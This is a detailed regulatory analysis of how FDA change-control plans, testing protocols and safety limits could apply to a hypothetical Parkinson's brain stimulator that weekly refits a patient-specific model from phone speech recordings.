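Innolitics strongly favors the trade. It argues that a premarket study tests one version in one group of patients, while monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics also sells regulatory services to companies that would save money from the trade. Lenz is more skeptical and notes that the FDA offered a similar trade in its guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

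The example device falls outside the paper's scope because its controller predicts scores and picks one of 11 currents but generates no content. The device could fall within scope if the manufacturer used a generative speech model to analyze the calls.

The paper's way of grading risk is still informative. It rates each function on how independently the software acts and how bad the consequences of an error could be. Advice to a patient on adjusting long-acting insulin already ranks high, even though the software only provides information. The example device would act fully autonomously, which is the top of the independence scale. One of the paper's 26 questions is which changes could stay within a manufacturer's own quality system, which is the point in dispute for weekly refits.

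None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is not guidance and does not address whether the agency has legal authority for these approaches. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026.

### A supplement for each change

Supplements are routine for established devices. In 2025, the FDA authorized 41 original PMAs and 2,210 PMA supplements, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL.

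The FDA took 70 days to approve a recent change to Medtronic's DBS software. FDA's *Humanitarian Device Exemption (HDE)* record H020007/S410 covers an update to the programming application that clinicians use for the company's dystonia system. The update changed how the application loads event logs, revised the user interface and fixed bugs. The FDA received the request on September 29, 2025, and approved it on December 8.

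The request went through the normal 75-day track for humanitarian device exemptions, which cover devices that treat rare conditions and are separate from the PMA route. PMA supplements have several tracks, including a 180-day track and a faster "real-time" review for minor changes. Still, 70 days is a fair example of how long an ordinary review of modest software changes to a brain stimulator takes.

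The example device would refit each patient's model ten times in those 70 days. If 1,000 patients used it and every refit needed a supplement, the FDA would receive more than 23 times as many PMA supplements as it authorized for all devices in 2025. The same wait is tolerable for a new input or a new indication, which might come up once every few years.

The dystonia record also weakens the argument that refits are too minor to matter to the FDA. If the agency reviews bug fixes in a clinician's application, it is hard to call a new model that selects a patient's brain stimulation trivial. One could reply that the bug fixes changed the code and a refit does not.

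### A plan in the original application or a later one

A manufacturer can propose a PCCP in the original PMA or in a supplement. Either way, the FDA has to find reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for the device, including each modification in the plan. Reviewers can picture the single later version that shared retraining would produce, but for patient refits they would have to judge thousands of models that don't exist yet by evaluating the procedure and limits used to create them.

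If a company includes the plan in its application from the start and can't resolve the plan's problems with the FDA, it can withdraw the plan, and the agency may still approve the device. Including the plan does make the review longer and more complicated.

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) suggests submitting the plan with the first change to a marketed device, to avoid delaying the launch. That would suit the example device, because the company could first sell a version with a frozen model, then use what it learned from those patients to support a plan for refits.

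The IMDRF document's five principles are that a plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, based on evidence, transparent, and designed for the product's whole life. The document allows for automatic changes and for changes specific to one patient, and it describes plans as an efficient way to handle changes that a manufacturer makes repeatedly. However, a footnote says that changes for a single hospital or patient "may not be allowable in certain jurisdictions." The document creates no legal requirements, so a manufacturer that got weekly refits approved in the United States might still have to disable them elsewhere.

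According to FDA staff, a PCCP applies only to the version of the device that the agency authorized it with. If the company makes a significant change outside the plan, it has to establish the plan again in its new submission. Medtronic's DBS line has had hundreds of supplements, so the maker of a similar product might have to do this often.

Each of those submissions should also summarize the changes already made under the plan. The FDA doesn't intend to review those changes again, but it needs to understand the device's current characteristics and performance. For software with one global version, the company can describe that version. After two years of weekly refits in 1,000 patients, the example device would have 1,000 current versions, and the company would have to describe how they vary.

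### A first version that asks a clinician

The most cautious route is to sell a first version in which a clinician confirms every change. The software would still collect recordings, refit the model and propose a setting, but the current would not change until a clinician accepted the proposal.

Requiring a person to confirm each new setting makes the dispute over whether a refit is a modification less urgent, because no new setting would reach the patient until someone had considered it. It doesn't settle the dispute, because changes that a person reviews can also need approval. With this step, the software would be similar to the programming aids that researchers have already tested in clinics.

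The workload is a serious drawback. At five minutes each, weekly reviews for 200 patients would take a clinic's staff about 17 hours a week, and they might start accepting proposals without much thought. The software could reduce the load by requesting a review only when it proposes a new setting, or once a month.

Confirmation is also a limited safeguard. A clinician can see that 2.6 mA is within the patient's range and can call to ask how the patient feels, but can't tell from the proposal whether the model has misclassified a cold as worsening disease.

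The first version would produce useful evidence, including how often clinicians rejected a proposal, why, and what happened to patients afterward. A high acceptance rate alone wouldn't show that the proposals were good. Removing the clinician later would be a major change, and the August discussion paper also ranks autonomous action as riskier than supervised action. The change would probably need a supplement with its own clinical data, gathered under an IDE. That supplement would be a good place to propose a PCCP for automatic refits.

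This order seems best for a device with so little precedent. It is slower than asking for automatic refits at the outset, but the FDA would judge the learning procedure on a record of its proposals in real patients.

### What the FDA has authorized so far

*FDA AI-Enabled Medical Device Authorization Pathways* (Laurent, 2026) reports that the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on September 5, 2026, though the agency cautions that the list is incomplete. Few of these devices have a PCCP. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a research letter by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who found PCCPs for 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. The FDA granted the first of these PCCPs in the third quarter of 2023.

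*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher rate, with 28 plans among 168 devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%). If both counts were right, only 15 plans would be left for 2023 and 2025 together, so the two teams probably selected or classified devices differently.

Radiology accounted for 15 of the 28 plans in 2024, neurology for four and anesthesiology for three. The four neurology plans are not necessarily for brain implants, because the FDA's neurology reviewers also handle diagnostic software. An earlier tally in Medtech Insight's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review* also found a sharp rise in plans in 2024, mostly for cardiovascular and radiology devices.

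Neither study reports how many plans cover an implant, a PMA device or automatic updates, and searches turn up no public example of a plan that covers any of these. Such a plan could still exist, since public records are incomplete. In Dabek and colleagues' sample, about 10% of the plans had no public list of modifications and 17% had no public description of the protocol. Fibresolve, the clearest published case of a plan in use, is diagnostic software with a locked model.

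The lack of precedent matters because the FDA says its experience with automatic changes will influence how it reviews them. The agency is still working out how to explain PCCPs to manufacturers. *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA's list of device news, includes an October 20, 2026, item on novel devices with PCCPs whose case examples are hypothetical.

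## Listing the permitted changes and setting their limits

In the Description of Modifications, a manufacturer commits to specific changes. For the example device, the description needs to specify which part of the software will change, how much it may change, and what result would count as a failure. The FDA could hardly approve "the software will keep adapting to each patient's speech," because that wording leaves out all three.

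### What an entry has to contain

The FDA's guidance recommends a short list of specific, testable changes, each marked as automatic or manual and as local or global. For each change, the manufacturer also states which part of the software will change, why, how well it must perform and how often the change is expected. For a local change, the manufacturer explains what conditions in a patient or at a site would justify it. For automatic changes, the guidance suggests "boundaries or guardrails" on how far they may go.

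That wording dates from December 2024, and the August 2025 reissue appears to keep the substance. *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a set of FDA slides on AI for mental health, cites the reissued guidance and describes the same contents. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the reissue has a decision flowchart and example scenarios, as the 2024 version did.

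Guerrieri's slides summarize the Description of Modifications as what a manufacturer "intends the algorithm to become as it learns." That suits a company that wants its imaging software to miss fewer tumors. But the maker of the example device has no particular response model in mind, because the model is meant to follow the patient and nobody knows in advance how the patient will change. The framework assumes that a manufacturer can describe the changed device beforehand. For weekly refits, the manufacturer can describe only the procedure and the limits within which the result must fall, so those limits matter more than they would for an ordinary update.

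The guidance's nearest parallel is a hypothetical program that recommends ventilator settings, which a healthcare provider then enters. The program's plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to work better at particular sites for patients with one condition. The FDA treats this as a single modification, even though only some sites receive the new model. By the same logic, weekly refits could be listed as one modification instead of 52,000 a year. The parallel is limited because in all six of the guidance's examples, the manufacturer makes the change itself, and none of the devices is an implant.

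The guidance also describes suitable changes as "intended to maintain or improve" safety or effectiveness. Bayesian optimization sometimes tries a setting mainly because its effect is uncertain, and a skeptical reviewer could call a week at such a setting an experiment on the patient. The manufacturer could answer that the search as a whole is meant to improve treatment and that clinicians also try out settings, but a clinician's trial lasts minutes, with the patient still in the room. The manufacturer's case would be stronger if the entry limited exploration, for instance to one untried setting every four weeks.

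### The three suitable types of change

The guidance lists three types of change that may belong in a plan. One is an improvement in measured performance. In the guidance's example, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity within a non-inferiority margin. This margin is set in advance and is the largest loss of performance a new version may show and still pass. Another type is a change to the device's inputs or compatibility, such as support for a new make of camera or an updated operating system.

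The remaining type of change adapts the device to a specific group within the population it already serves. The maker of the example device might adapt it for Mandarin speakers if the original data included too few of them. Pitch distinguishes words in Mandarin, so pitch variation may not mean what it does in English.

The patient monitor also shows how strict the rule on intended use and indications is. After retraining the model, the manufacturer finds that it can also predict deterioration before it begins. The manufacturer needs a new submission before it can claim this, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. Similarly, if the example device's software could predict falls from speech, its manufacturer could not add that claim under its plan, however accurate the predictions were.

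### Could a plan add voice to an approved stimulator?

In another of the guidance's examples, software analyzes photographs of skin lesions. The manufacturer validated it with one camera, and the plan allows phones and tablets whose cameras meet minimum specifications. Two new phones meet them, and the software performs equally well on both, so the manufacturer adds them without a submission. The manufacturer later wants to use a thermographic camera, which records heat, but this needs a new submission because the plan doesn't list that type of camera. A version for patients to use themselves also needs a new submission, because it would bring risks that the plan doesn't address.

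Suppose a company sells an adaptive stimulator that responds to brain signals and wants to add voice as an input. The FDA objected to the thermal camera only because the plan had left it out, so the same objection would apply if the company's plan doesn't mention voice. The case is harder if the plan lists voice from the start, because a plan can cover some new types of input.

But voice control would almost certainly need its own supplement. The guidance's example, the patient's age, is one number that changes predictably, whereas voice would be a stream of recordings from a separate device outside the body. Even a thermal camera images the same lesion as an ordinary one, but the local field potential and the voice reflect different effects of the disease and the treatment. They can disagree, for instance when a current that suppresses the brain rhythm also slurs the patient's speech. The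 controller would then need a rule for which signal to follow, and the company would need a trial to show that the rule was safe.

The company might have more success with a smaller addition. If the software only told the clinician that a patient's speech had changed, and didn't change the current, a mistake would lead to an unnecessary phone call or visit. This alert might still count as a new function, so the company would need to ask the FDA first.

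### Narrower advice for devices with a PMA

Under the FDA's August 2024 draft guidance for all types of devices, a plan for a 510(k) or De Novo device could include even significant changes, provided they altered existing risks without adding new ones. The draft is stricter for PMA devices, generally restricting plans to manufacturing changes and minor changes, meaning those the FDA would typically handle in a real-time supplement.

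The draft lists several kinds of change as generally unsuitable for any plan, including a different control mechanism or operating principle, a new patient population, anything that may need new clinical data, and a fix for a recall or safety issue. Adding voice control to a brain-signal stimulator would probably be excluded both as a different control mechanism and as a change that may need new clinical data. Under the last exclusion, if a flaw in the example device's refitting software harmed patients, the manufacturer could not use the plan to release the repair.

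Retraining the scoring model and adding new phones resemble the minor software changes that the draft accepts for improving performance or compatibility. Weekly refits are less certain to qualify. The manufacturer could argue that the control mechanism stays the same because the learning procedure never changes, and that the original trial already supplied the clinical data. A reviewer might reply that the control mechanism is the rule for choosing a patient's stimulation, and that replacing that rule every week is not a minor change. The manufacturer's argument is stronger if every refit must choose among settings that a clinician has already tried in that patient.

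The draft also seems to conflict with the later, final guidance for AI devices. The draft would generally exclude changes that may need new clinical data, but in the final guidance's ventilator example, the manufacturer collects additional clinical performance data and checks patient outcomes and adverse events under the plan.

None of the draft's advice is in force. In the webinar FDA's *Draft Guidance* (2024), Jessica Paulsen told manufacturers that the draft was not for implementation. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the final version as a top priority, but in May 2026 the FDA's page still marked it as a draft. Searches found no final version since then. According to Taylor, the fiscal 2027 priorities include one final guidance held over from the previous year, but that may be the one on managing AI devices throughout their life. The FDA has said it may revise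 the AI guidance to match the draft once the draft is final, so an implant maker would be wise to prepare for the narrower version.

### Three entries for the example device

A Description of Modifications for the example device could contain these entries. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Weekly refit | Yearly retraining | New microphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | One patient's predicted scores at the 11 settings | The scoring model | The list of phone models whose recordings the software accepts |
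| Reason | The patient's disease and medication change | More recordings can make the scores less noisy | Patients replace their phones |
| Method | Automatic | Manual | Manual |
| Reach | Local | Global | Global |
| Frequency | Once a week | At most once a year | At most four times a year |
| Condition | At least three usable calls and five tapping tests that week | New recordings from the intended patients | The microphone meets the listed specifications |
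| Stays fixed | Pulse width, frequency, contacts, scoring model, and the noise and correlations the model assumes | The speech features, and equal weights for voice and movement | The scoring model |
| Limits | 2.0 to 3.0 mA; 0.1 mA a day; no predicted score moves more than 5 points in one refit; refits stop if the four-week average score falls more than 5 points below the patient's baseline | On stored recordings, no patient's average score at any setting moves more than 0.5 points | No speech feature shifts by more than a quarter of levodopa's average effect |

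The limit on yearly retraining is tight because small differences in score decide the current. In the earlier example, 2.5 mA scored only 1.5 points higher than 3.0 mA. If each setting's score can move up or down by half a point, that lead cannot shrink below half a point. The limit still allows improvement, since retraining aims to make each week's score less noisy without raising or lowering it. An update that moves the scores further might be better, but it would change which settings patients receive, so the manufacturer should submit it separately.

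The limit for microphones depends on the size of the effect the software has to detect. In the German study by Thies and colleagues, a quarter of levodopa's average effect was 0.02 for jitter, 0.10 for shimmer and 5 milliseconds for pause length. A new phone that shifted the measurements by more than these amounts could make a patient seem to have changed medication.

The list of permitted phone models should also name operating system versions, because phones process sound before an app receives it, and an update can change this processing even when the microphone stays the same. Many phones reduce background noise and amplify quiet speech, which could hide the loss of loudness that the software is meant to measure. The software should reject recordings from any combination of phone and operating system version that the manufacturer has not tested.

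The plan should not include a fourth entry that lets the software raise its own upper limit, such as: "If the patient's score stays low for eight weeks at 3.0 mA, the software may raise the upper limit by 0.1 mA." This entry is specific, slow and easy to test, but it would let the model change the range that protects the patient from the model's mistakes. If the score is low because 3.0 mA is slurring the patient's speech, the software would wait eight weeks and then make the problem worse. It would also have no recordings from this patient above 3.0 mA on which to base a prediction. A clinician can widen the range at a visit after trying the higher strength in person, which is ordinary programming and needs no entry.

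### A range in milliamperes

The clinician-set range is the easiest limit to enforce because the implant can reject any command outside 2.0 to 3.0 mA, even if the phone software fails. But a limit on current works only while the other settings stay fixed. Increasing the pulse width from 60 to 90 microseconds, for example, would deliver 50% more charge per pulse at the same 3.0 mA.

The effects of the settings within the range also change over time. Suppose side effects began at 3.4 mA when the clinician set this patient's range. Two years later, her neurologist has increased her levodopa, and she now develops dyskinesia at 2.8 mA, so three of the 11 permitted settings have become harmful. Her disease has also progressed, and 2.0 mA no longer controls her symptoms when she is on medication. The device has never left its range, so it would still pass a check against the plan.

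The condition of the electrode also matters. A current-controlled generator raises its voltage when tissue resistance increases, so a 2.5 mA setting still delivers 2.5 mA. But if the lead has slipped by a millimeter or two, the same current reaches different tissue. If the insulation between two wires in the lead fails, some of the current can leave through a contact the clinician didn't choose.

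One remedy is to give the range an expiry date. The entry could require a clinician to confirm the range every six months and after any change in Parkinson's medication, and could suspend refits until the clinician has done so. The clinician should recheck the 2.5 mA fallback at the same visit, because the same changes can make it unsuitable.

### Rate, model and effect

The limit of 0.1 mA a day prevents sudden jumps, but it doesn't stop a model from steadily moving the current in the wrong direction. Some symptoms take weeks to respond, so the current could go from 2.5 to 3.0 mA before the effect of the first step was clear. Adding a limit of 0.2 mA in any four weeks would suit those symptoms better. It would also slow the search for a good setting, because going from 2.5 to 3.0 mA would take eight weeks instead of five days. A rate limit can keep a patient at a bad setting, so the fallback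 has to be exempt.

Limits on the model can stop a faulty refit before the current changes. For example, the 5-point limit would catch a bug that inverted a patient's scores. But it is a poor guide to what the patient will experience. If the predictions at 2.5 and 2.9 mA are 73.0 and 72.8, a change of 0.3 points can reverse their order and raise the current by 0.4 mA. If every prediction drops by 6 points because the patient has a cold, the refit exceeds the limit even though the settings rank in the same order.

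The 5-point limit also loosens as the model collects more scores. With the figures from the earlier example, a first weekly score 10 points away from the prediction moves the prediction by 5. After six weeks at the same setting, the next score would have to be 40 points away to move it that far. The manufacturer could tighten the limit over time, but the software would then reject more scores that reflect real changes in the patient's condition.

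The model's assumptions also need limits. Suppose a refit could change the software's estimate of the noise in a weekly score, and lowered it from 5 points to 3. After six weeks at one setting, the standard deviation of the predicted score there would be 1.2 points instead of 1.9. If the predicted score were 71, the setting would now pass the 68-point safety check it would otherwise have failed, even though the patient was no better. The entry for weekly refits therefore keeps the noise and correlations fixed.

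A limit on the measured effect tracks the patient's condition most directly. It can detect a decline whether the cause is the disease, a new drug or a damaged lead. But it acts only after the patient has gotten worse, and averaging out noise in the scores delays it further. If weekly scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the score will drop by more than 5 points between two weeks about 24% of the time even when the patient hasn't changed. Comparing four-week averages reduces that to 8%, or about one false alarm a year if the software makes the comparison every four weeks. This comparison would catch a real decline of 10 points 92% of the time, but a decline of 5 points only half the time.

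An effect limit also cannot detect problems that the score does not measure. The example device measures speech and finger tapping, so a patient could become apathetic or start to fall without triggering the limit. The manufacturer could base a second limit on a symptom diary that the patient keeps for three days before each clinic visit. The diary would supply far less data than the phone, but a faulty microphone or scoring model could not distort it.

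## Testing an update before it reaches the patient

A limit on measured effect stops a bad update only after it has affected the patient for a while. The tests in the Modification Protocol should catch a bad update sooner. By following the protocol, the manufacturer produces the evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA and keeps it in its own records.

### Separate data for training and testing

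Engineers use training data to build a model, tuning data to choose between a few trained versions, and test data to measure how well the chosen version works. The FDA wants manufacturers to ensure that nobody developing the model has access to the test data. According to Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the December 2024 text, test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training or tuning data.

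The manufacturer can follow this advice when it retrains the scoring model each year. Suppose it collects recordings from 300 patients at 12 clinics. It could train and tune the model on patients from nine clinics and test it on patients from the other three. If it split the data by recording instead, the model might do well on the test because its training data included the same patients' voices. The manufacturer also needs new test patients each year. If engineers try five versions on the same 60 people and keep the best, part of that version's advantage will be luck. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this.

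The advice to test on separate data is hard to apply to the weekly refit. One patient makes four or five calls a week, so setting one aside gives a test set of a single call. That call also comes from the same phone as the calls used for the refit, and the patient may have had the same cold during all of them.

When a new weekly score arrives, the software could instead check how well last week's model predicted the score before adding it to the patient's history and training on it. This tests last week's model on new data, but it doesn't test the updated model, and it covers only the setting the patient was using.

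The test is also weak. If the standard deviation is 2 points for the prediction and 5 points for the noise in the weekly score, an error of up to 10.8 points is within two standard deviations. A model whose prediction is wrong by 5 points would exceed that limit in only about one week in eight.

### Triggers, pass criteria and failures

The protocol should also state what triggers retraining. The FDA's examples are a certain amount of new data, a drift in the data, or a fixed interval. For the three entries in the example device's Description of Modifications, a protocol might look like this (the numbers are again illustrative):

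| | Weekly refit | Yearly retraining | New microphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A week with at least three usable calls and five tapping tests | A year since the last version and 300 newly recorded patients | A phone model that patients have started to buy |
| Training data | The patient's own weekly scores | Patients at nine clinics | None |
| Test data | The newest score, before the software adds it | Patients at three other clinics | 30 people recorded on an old and a new phone at once |
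| Pass criteria | Prediction error within two standard deviations; correct answer on a stored practice case | Weekly noise at a constant setting falls by at least 10%; response to levodopa stays at 90% or more of the original's | No speech feature shifts by more than a quarter of levodopa's average effect |
| Reviewer | Software | Engineers and a clinician | Engineers |

Each change would also have to stay within the limits in its entry.

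The levodopa criterion is there because a scoring model can become less noisy by responding less to real changes in the patient. If the new version blended each week's recordings with those from the month before, its scores would be steadier, but it would take weeks to register a decline. The manufacturer can detect this problem by scoring recordings made before and after a levodopa dose. The FDA similarly asks how a manufacturer will ensure that improving one measure doesn't unacceptably worsen another.

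The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. A series of small losses in performance could pass every comparison with the most recent version.

If an update fails its test, the manufacturer must not install it and may repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. For example, if a server fault had corrupted half the test recordings, the engineers could restore them and repeat the test.

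This exception assumes that people investigate failures. With 1,000 patients refitted weekly and a failure rate of 2%, 1,040 refits would fail each year. Under a simpler rule, the software would discard any failed refit, keep the previous model and wait for another week of data. The previous model may be out of date by then, so a clinician should get involved after several failures in a row.

### Choosing a reference standard

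The weekly checks can confirm that the software ran correctly but not that the patient is doing well, because the software itself produces the score. To check how the patient is doing, the manufacturer needs a reference standard, the measurement treated as the truth when a model is trained or tested. The FDA asks manufacturers to justify their choice of standard and state its uncertainty. No single measurement establishes how severe someone's Parkinson's is on a given day, so the manufacturer has to choose among imperfect ones.

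Clinician ratings are the most established measure. In the standard motor examination, a clinician gives 33 scores from 0 to 4 for signs such as rigidity, tremor and gait, and a higher total is worse. The clinician doesn't need to know which version of the software is running. But the examination covers only a few minutes of the patient's week, and just one of the 33 scores is for speech. If a patient's speech worsened from a score of 1, where every word is easy to understand, to 3, where some sentences are hard to understand, the total would rise by only 2 points.

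The ratings also vary a lot. In the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) for Medtronic's adaptive stimulator, participants' average motor score changed between fixed and adaptive stimulation by 1.7 points in single-threshold mode and 2.6 in dual-threshold mode, while individual scores changed by as much as 26 points.

Diaries cover the hours that a clinic visit misses, and the FDA accepted them as the basis for the main endpoint in ADAPT-PD. They are demanding to keep, since a day counted in that trial only if the patient had filled in at least 21 of its 24 hours. The categories are also broad: "off," "on" with or without dyskinesia, and asleep. So a patient who was "on" all afternoon but could not make herself understood on the phone would still record the afternoon as "on."

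Wearables provide the most data with the least effort, but the watch performed poorly in ADAPT-PD, so a manufacturer would have to validate a wearable against another measure before using it as the reference standard.

Speech ratings measure what the motor examination mostly leaves out. Listeners who don't know the settings could write down what they hear, and the rating would be the share of words they get right. If they listened to the same recordings the software scored, a faulty microphone that muffled a call would lower the software's score and make the listeners miss words, so the rating would seem to confirm the score. The FDA specifically asks whether errors in an imperfect reference standard are independent of the software's errors or tend to occur together. The manufacturer could avoid most of these shared errors by recording the patient separately in the clinic with a good microphone.

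It is probably best to use clinician ratings for movement, listener ratings for speech and diaries for daily life, and to require an update to pass all three tests. A bad update is then less likely to pass by chance, but a good update is also more likely to fail. If each test has a 90% chance of passing a good update and the results are independent, the update passes all three only 73% of the time. The manufacturer would need more data to bring that back up to 90%.

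### The ventilator example

The reference standard is difficult to change after approval. In the FDA's hypothetical ventilator example, the manufacturer retrains its software as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. According to Innolitics' transcript, the manufacturer needs a new submission because it did not carry out the modification in the agreed way, even though the plan listed that modification.

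This could easily happen to the example device. Suppose the protocol calls for in-person motor examinations, and the clinics then move most follow-up visits to video. A clinician can't feel a patient's wrist over video, so the ratings would have to leave out rigidity. The manufacturer could prepare for this by including a video alternative in the original protocol, with data on how its scores compare with those of the full examination.

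The ventilator software only recommends settings, so a healthcare provider can reject a bad one. Its manufacturer still checks patient outcomes and adverse events after retraining. The maker of a stimulator that applies its own settings should expect to provide at least as much evidence.

### Why stored recordings can't settle the matter

Testing on stored recordings is cheap and harmless, and the manufacturer can learn most of what it needs to know about a new scoring model this way. If it has a recording from last March and a motor rating from the same day, it can fairly test whether the new model would have scored the patient correctly, because the rating doesn't depend on which model the company installs later.

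Testing on stored recordings works less well for the response model, whose predictions determine the current. The recordings show how the patient spoke at the settings the old model chose. A new model would choose different settings, which would change the patient's speech, and the next refit would use that speech. After a few weeks, the patient could be in a situation that none of the recordings represent.

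The FDA asks manufacturers to consider whether testing on a database is enough to address a change's risks, such as when the software controls hardware. Database testing isn't enough for the example device's response model.

### Estimating the effect from past data

Off-policy evaluation methods estimate how a new decision rule would have performed, using records collected under an old one. *contextual* (2018), a paper on software for testing such rules, notes that trying a poor rule on patients can be dangerous or unethical, while old records already exist. But these records contain only the results of the old rule's choices, not of the alternatives.

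The simplest method, called replay, keeps only the occasions when the new model would have chosen the setting the patient actually received. Suppose a patient spent 30 weeks of last year at 2.5 mA, 14 at 2.6 mA and eight at 2.4 mA. If the new model would have chosen 2.6 mA throughout, replay can use only 14 weeks, and those might all follow a change in medication. If it would have chosen 2.8 mA, replay can't use any of the data, because the patient never received that current.

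Another method reweights the records:

V = (1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ) / b(aᵢ)] × rᵢ

Here V is the estimated average score under the new rule, n is the number of weeks, aᵢ is the setting used in week i and rᵢ is that week's score. π(aᵢ) is the new rule's probability of choosing that setting, and b(aᵢ) is the old rule's. If the old rule chose 2.8 mA 5% of the time and the new rule would always choose it, the score from each week at 2.8 mA gets a weight of 20.

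The formula fails when the new rule chooses a setting that the old rule would never have chosen. This is usual for the example device, because its search algorithm always takes the best candidate that passes the safety check. The designers could, for example, have the software occasionally pick at random between two settings that pass. But if it had a 5% chance of choosing 2.8 mA each week, it would use that setting for only two or three weeks a year. With weekly noise of 5 points, the average over those weeks would have a standard error of about 3 points, as large as the differences the manufacturer wants to detect.

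The second model that Gao and colleagues used to rank their DBS controllers avoids this problem. They ran each proposed controller on the model many times and averaged the returns, which can estimate results for sequences of settings that never occurred. But the estimates are only as accurate as the model, and the example device's records would vary much less than Gao and colleagues' data, which included randomly varied strengths. The manufacturer should use such estimates as Gao and colleagues did, to reject poor candidates before testing the rest on patients.

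### Simulation and shadow running

In a simulation, the manufacturer decides how each imaginary patient responds to stimulation, so it knows the right answer and can check whether the software finds it. It could run 1,000 patients through two years of refits in an afternoon, giving some of them colds, new phones or altered pill schedules. Simulation is the best way to find programming errors and to see what the software does in rare situations, such as a month without calls.

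A simulation can't reveal a reaction that its designers didn't think of. If they assume a change in current takes full effect within a week, the software may perform well on simulated patients but badly on real ones whose walking takes six weeks to respond.

In shadow running, the new software calculates a setting from a real patient's recordings while the old software still controls the stimulator. The manufacturer can see whether the new version works with ordinary calls, how often it disagrees with the old one, and whether it proposes anything alarming. If the new version proposes 3.0 mA for a patient with slurred speech, someone can investigate before the patient receives that current.

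But when the two versions disagree, shadow running doesn't show which one is right, because the patient never receives the new version's setting. If the old version keeps a patient at 2.5 mA for eight weeks while the new one proposes 2.8 mA, the manufacturer just gets eight more weeks of recordings at 2.5 mA. The new version also learns only from speech produced at the old version's settings, so it might behave differently once it controls the stimulator.

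### Crossover tests in the clinic

A crossover test compares the old and new settings by trying both on the same patient in random order. A staff member could set the stimulator to 2.5 mA and then 2.8 mA, or the reverse, while neither the patient nor the rater knows which setting is on. Of the methods here, only this one shows how the patient responds to the new setting.

A crossover test can work within one visit for rigidity and tremor, and it quickly shows whether the new setting slurs the patient's speech. It will miss benefits and side effects that take weeks to appear, and its results come from one day, at one point in the medication cycle. It also compares settings rather than models. If both versions of the model currently recommend 2.6 mA, the test can't distinguish them, even if their predictions at 2.9 mA are far apart and would lead to different choices next month.

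The manufacturer could run longer comparisons at home, but the device limits how quickly the current can change. Moving between 2.5 and 2.8 mA takes three days, so a patient who switched every week would have only about four or five days at each setting.

### One patient can't provide enough ratings

Suppose the protocol requires a crossover test to show that a refitted model is no more than 3 points worse than the previous one on the clinician's motor rating. Those 3 points are the non-inferiority margin. Each pair of ratings, one with each version, gives a difference, and the differences have a standard deviation of 6 points. The manufacturer accepts a 2.5% chance of passing a model that is exactly 3 points worse, and wants a 90% chance of passing one that is equally good. The number of pairs it needs is

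n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 6² / 3² ≈ 42

where 1.96 and 1.28 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 2.5% and the 90%.

At one pair a week, the test takes 42 weeks. If the device keeps refitting during the test, it will have replaced the model about 42 times, so the result will apply to a model that is most of a year old. If the device stops refitting until the test is over, the patient loses the benefit of weekly refitting. Collecting all the ratings at once would take 21 hours, at 15 minutes for each of the 84 examinations, and the same good or bad day would affect them all.

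A smaller test would be of little use. With one pair, the new model would pass only if it appeared at least 8.8 points better than the old one, so an equally good model would pass just 7% of the time. The manufacturer could widen the margin to keep the 90% chance of passing, but with one pair the margin would have to be about 19 points. That is most of the 24-point average improvement from a large dose of levodopa in the Bern speech study.

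The assumption of 6 points may also be optimistic. In ADAPT-PD, the change in motor score between fixed and adaptive stimulation had a standard deviation of 7.2 points in dual-threshold mode and 9.9 in single-threshold mode, according to the FDA. With those figures, the formula gives 61 and 115 pairs. These standard deviations include differences between patients as well as measurement noise, so the standard deviation for one patient could be lower.

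The number of pairs the test needs also depends on how good the new model really is. If it is 1 point better than the old one, 24 pairs are enough, but if it is 1 point worse, the test needs 95. Weekly refits usually make small changes, so for a typical update the manufacturer would need most of a year of clinic visits to confirm that the new model was very similar to the old one.

The framework assumes that a manufacturer can finish testing a version before installing it. That is reasonable for a scoring model that stays in use for a year and can be tested on thousands of recordings, but unrealistic for a response model that lasts a week and is specific to one patient.

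### Testing the learning procedure instead

The manufacturer could instead test the procedure that produces the models. Each patient would then supply one comparison, and the sample could grow by adding patients instead of weeks. For example, 120 patients could spend six months with weekly refits and six months with the model frozen at its first version, in random order, with raters unaware of which period was which. Assuming the larger standard deviation from ADAPT-PD, 120 patients would be just enough for a 3-point margin if few dropped out.

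The result would apply to the whole refitting procedure, including its safety checks and mistakes. ADAPT-PD also tested a method of choosing settings, and nobody expected Medtronic to run a separate trial of the thresholds chosen for each new patient.

An average over many patients can hide serious harm to a few. If learning improves the scores of 90% of patients by 2 points and worsens those of the rest by 10, the average improves by 0.8 points and the procedure passes. The protocol therefore also needs a criterion for individual harm, such as evidence that fewer than 5% of patients get worse by more than 10 points. Even if no patient in the trial got that much worse, it would need 72 people to establish this with 97.5% confidence, or 367 to establish that the rate is below 1%.

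One pair of ratings per patient would be too few for this criterion. With a standard deviation of 6 points, noise alone would make about 5% of patients appear to lose more than 10 points. Four pairs per patient would reduce that to less than 0.1%.

The trial must also count everyone who starts it, because patients who feel worse may make fewer calls or leave. Excluding them would make the procedure look better than it is, as it did with the success rates in ADAPT-PD. The FDA asks manufacturers to state whether their main analysis will include every participant or only those who followed the protocol.

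The trial evidence would apply only while the procedure stayed the same and the patients resembled those in the trial. A new search algorithm would need a new trial. A new scoring model might need one too, because every refit relies on its scores.

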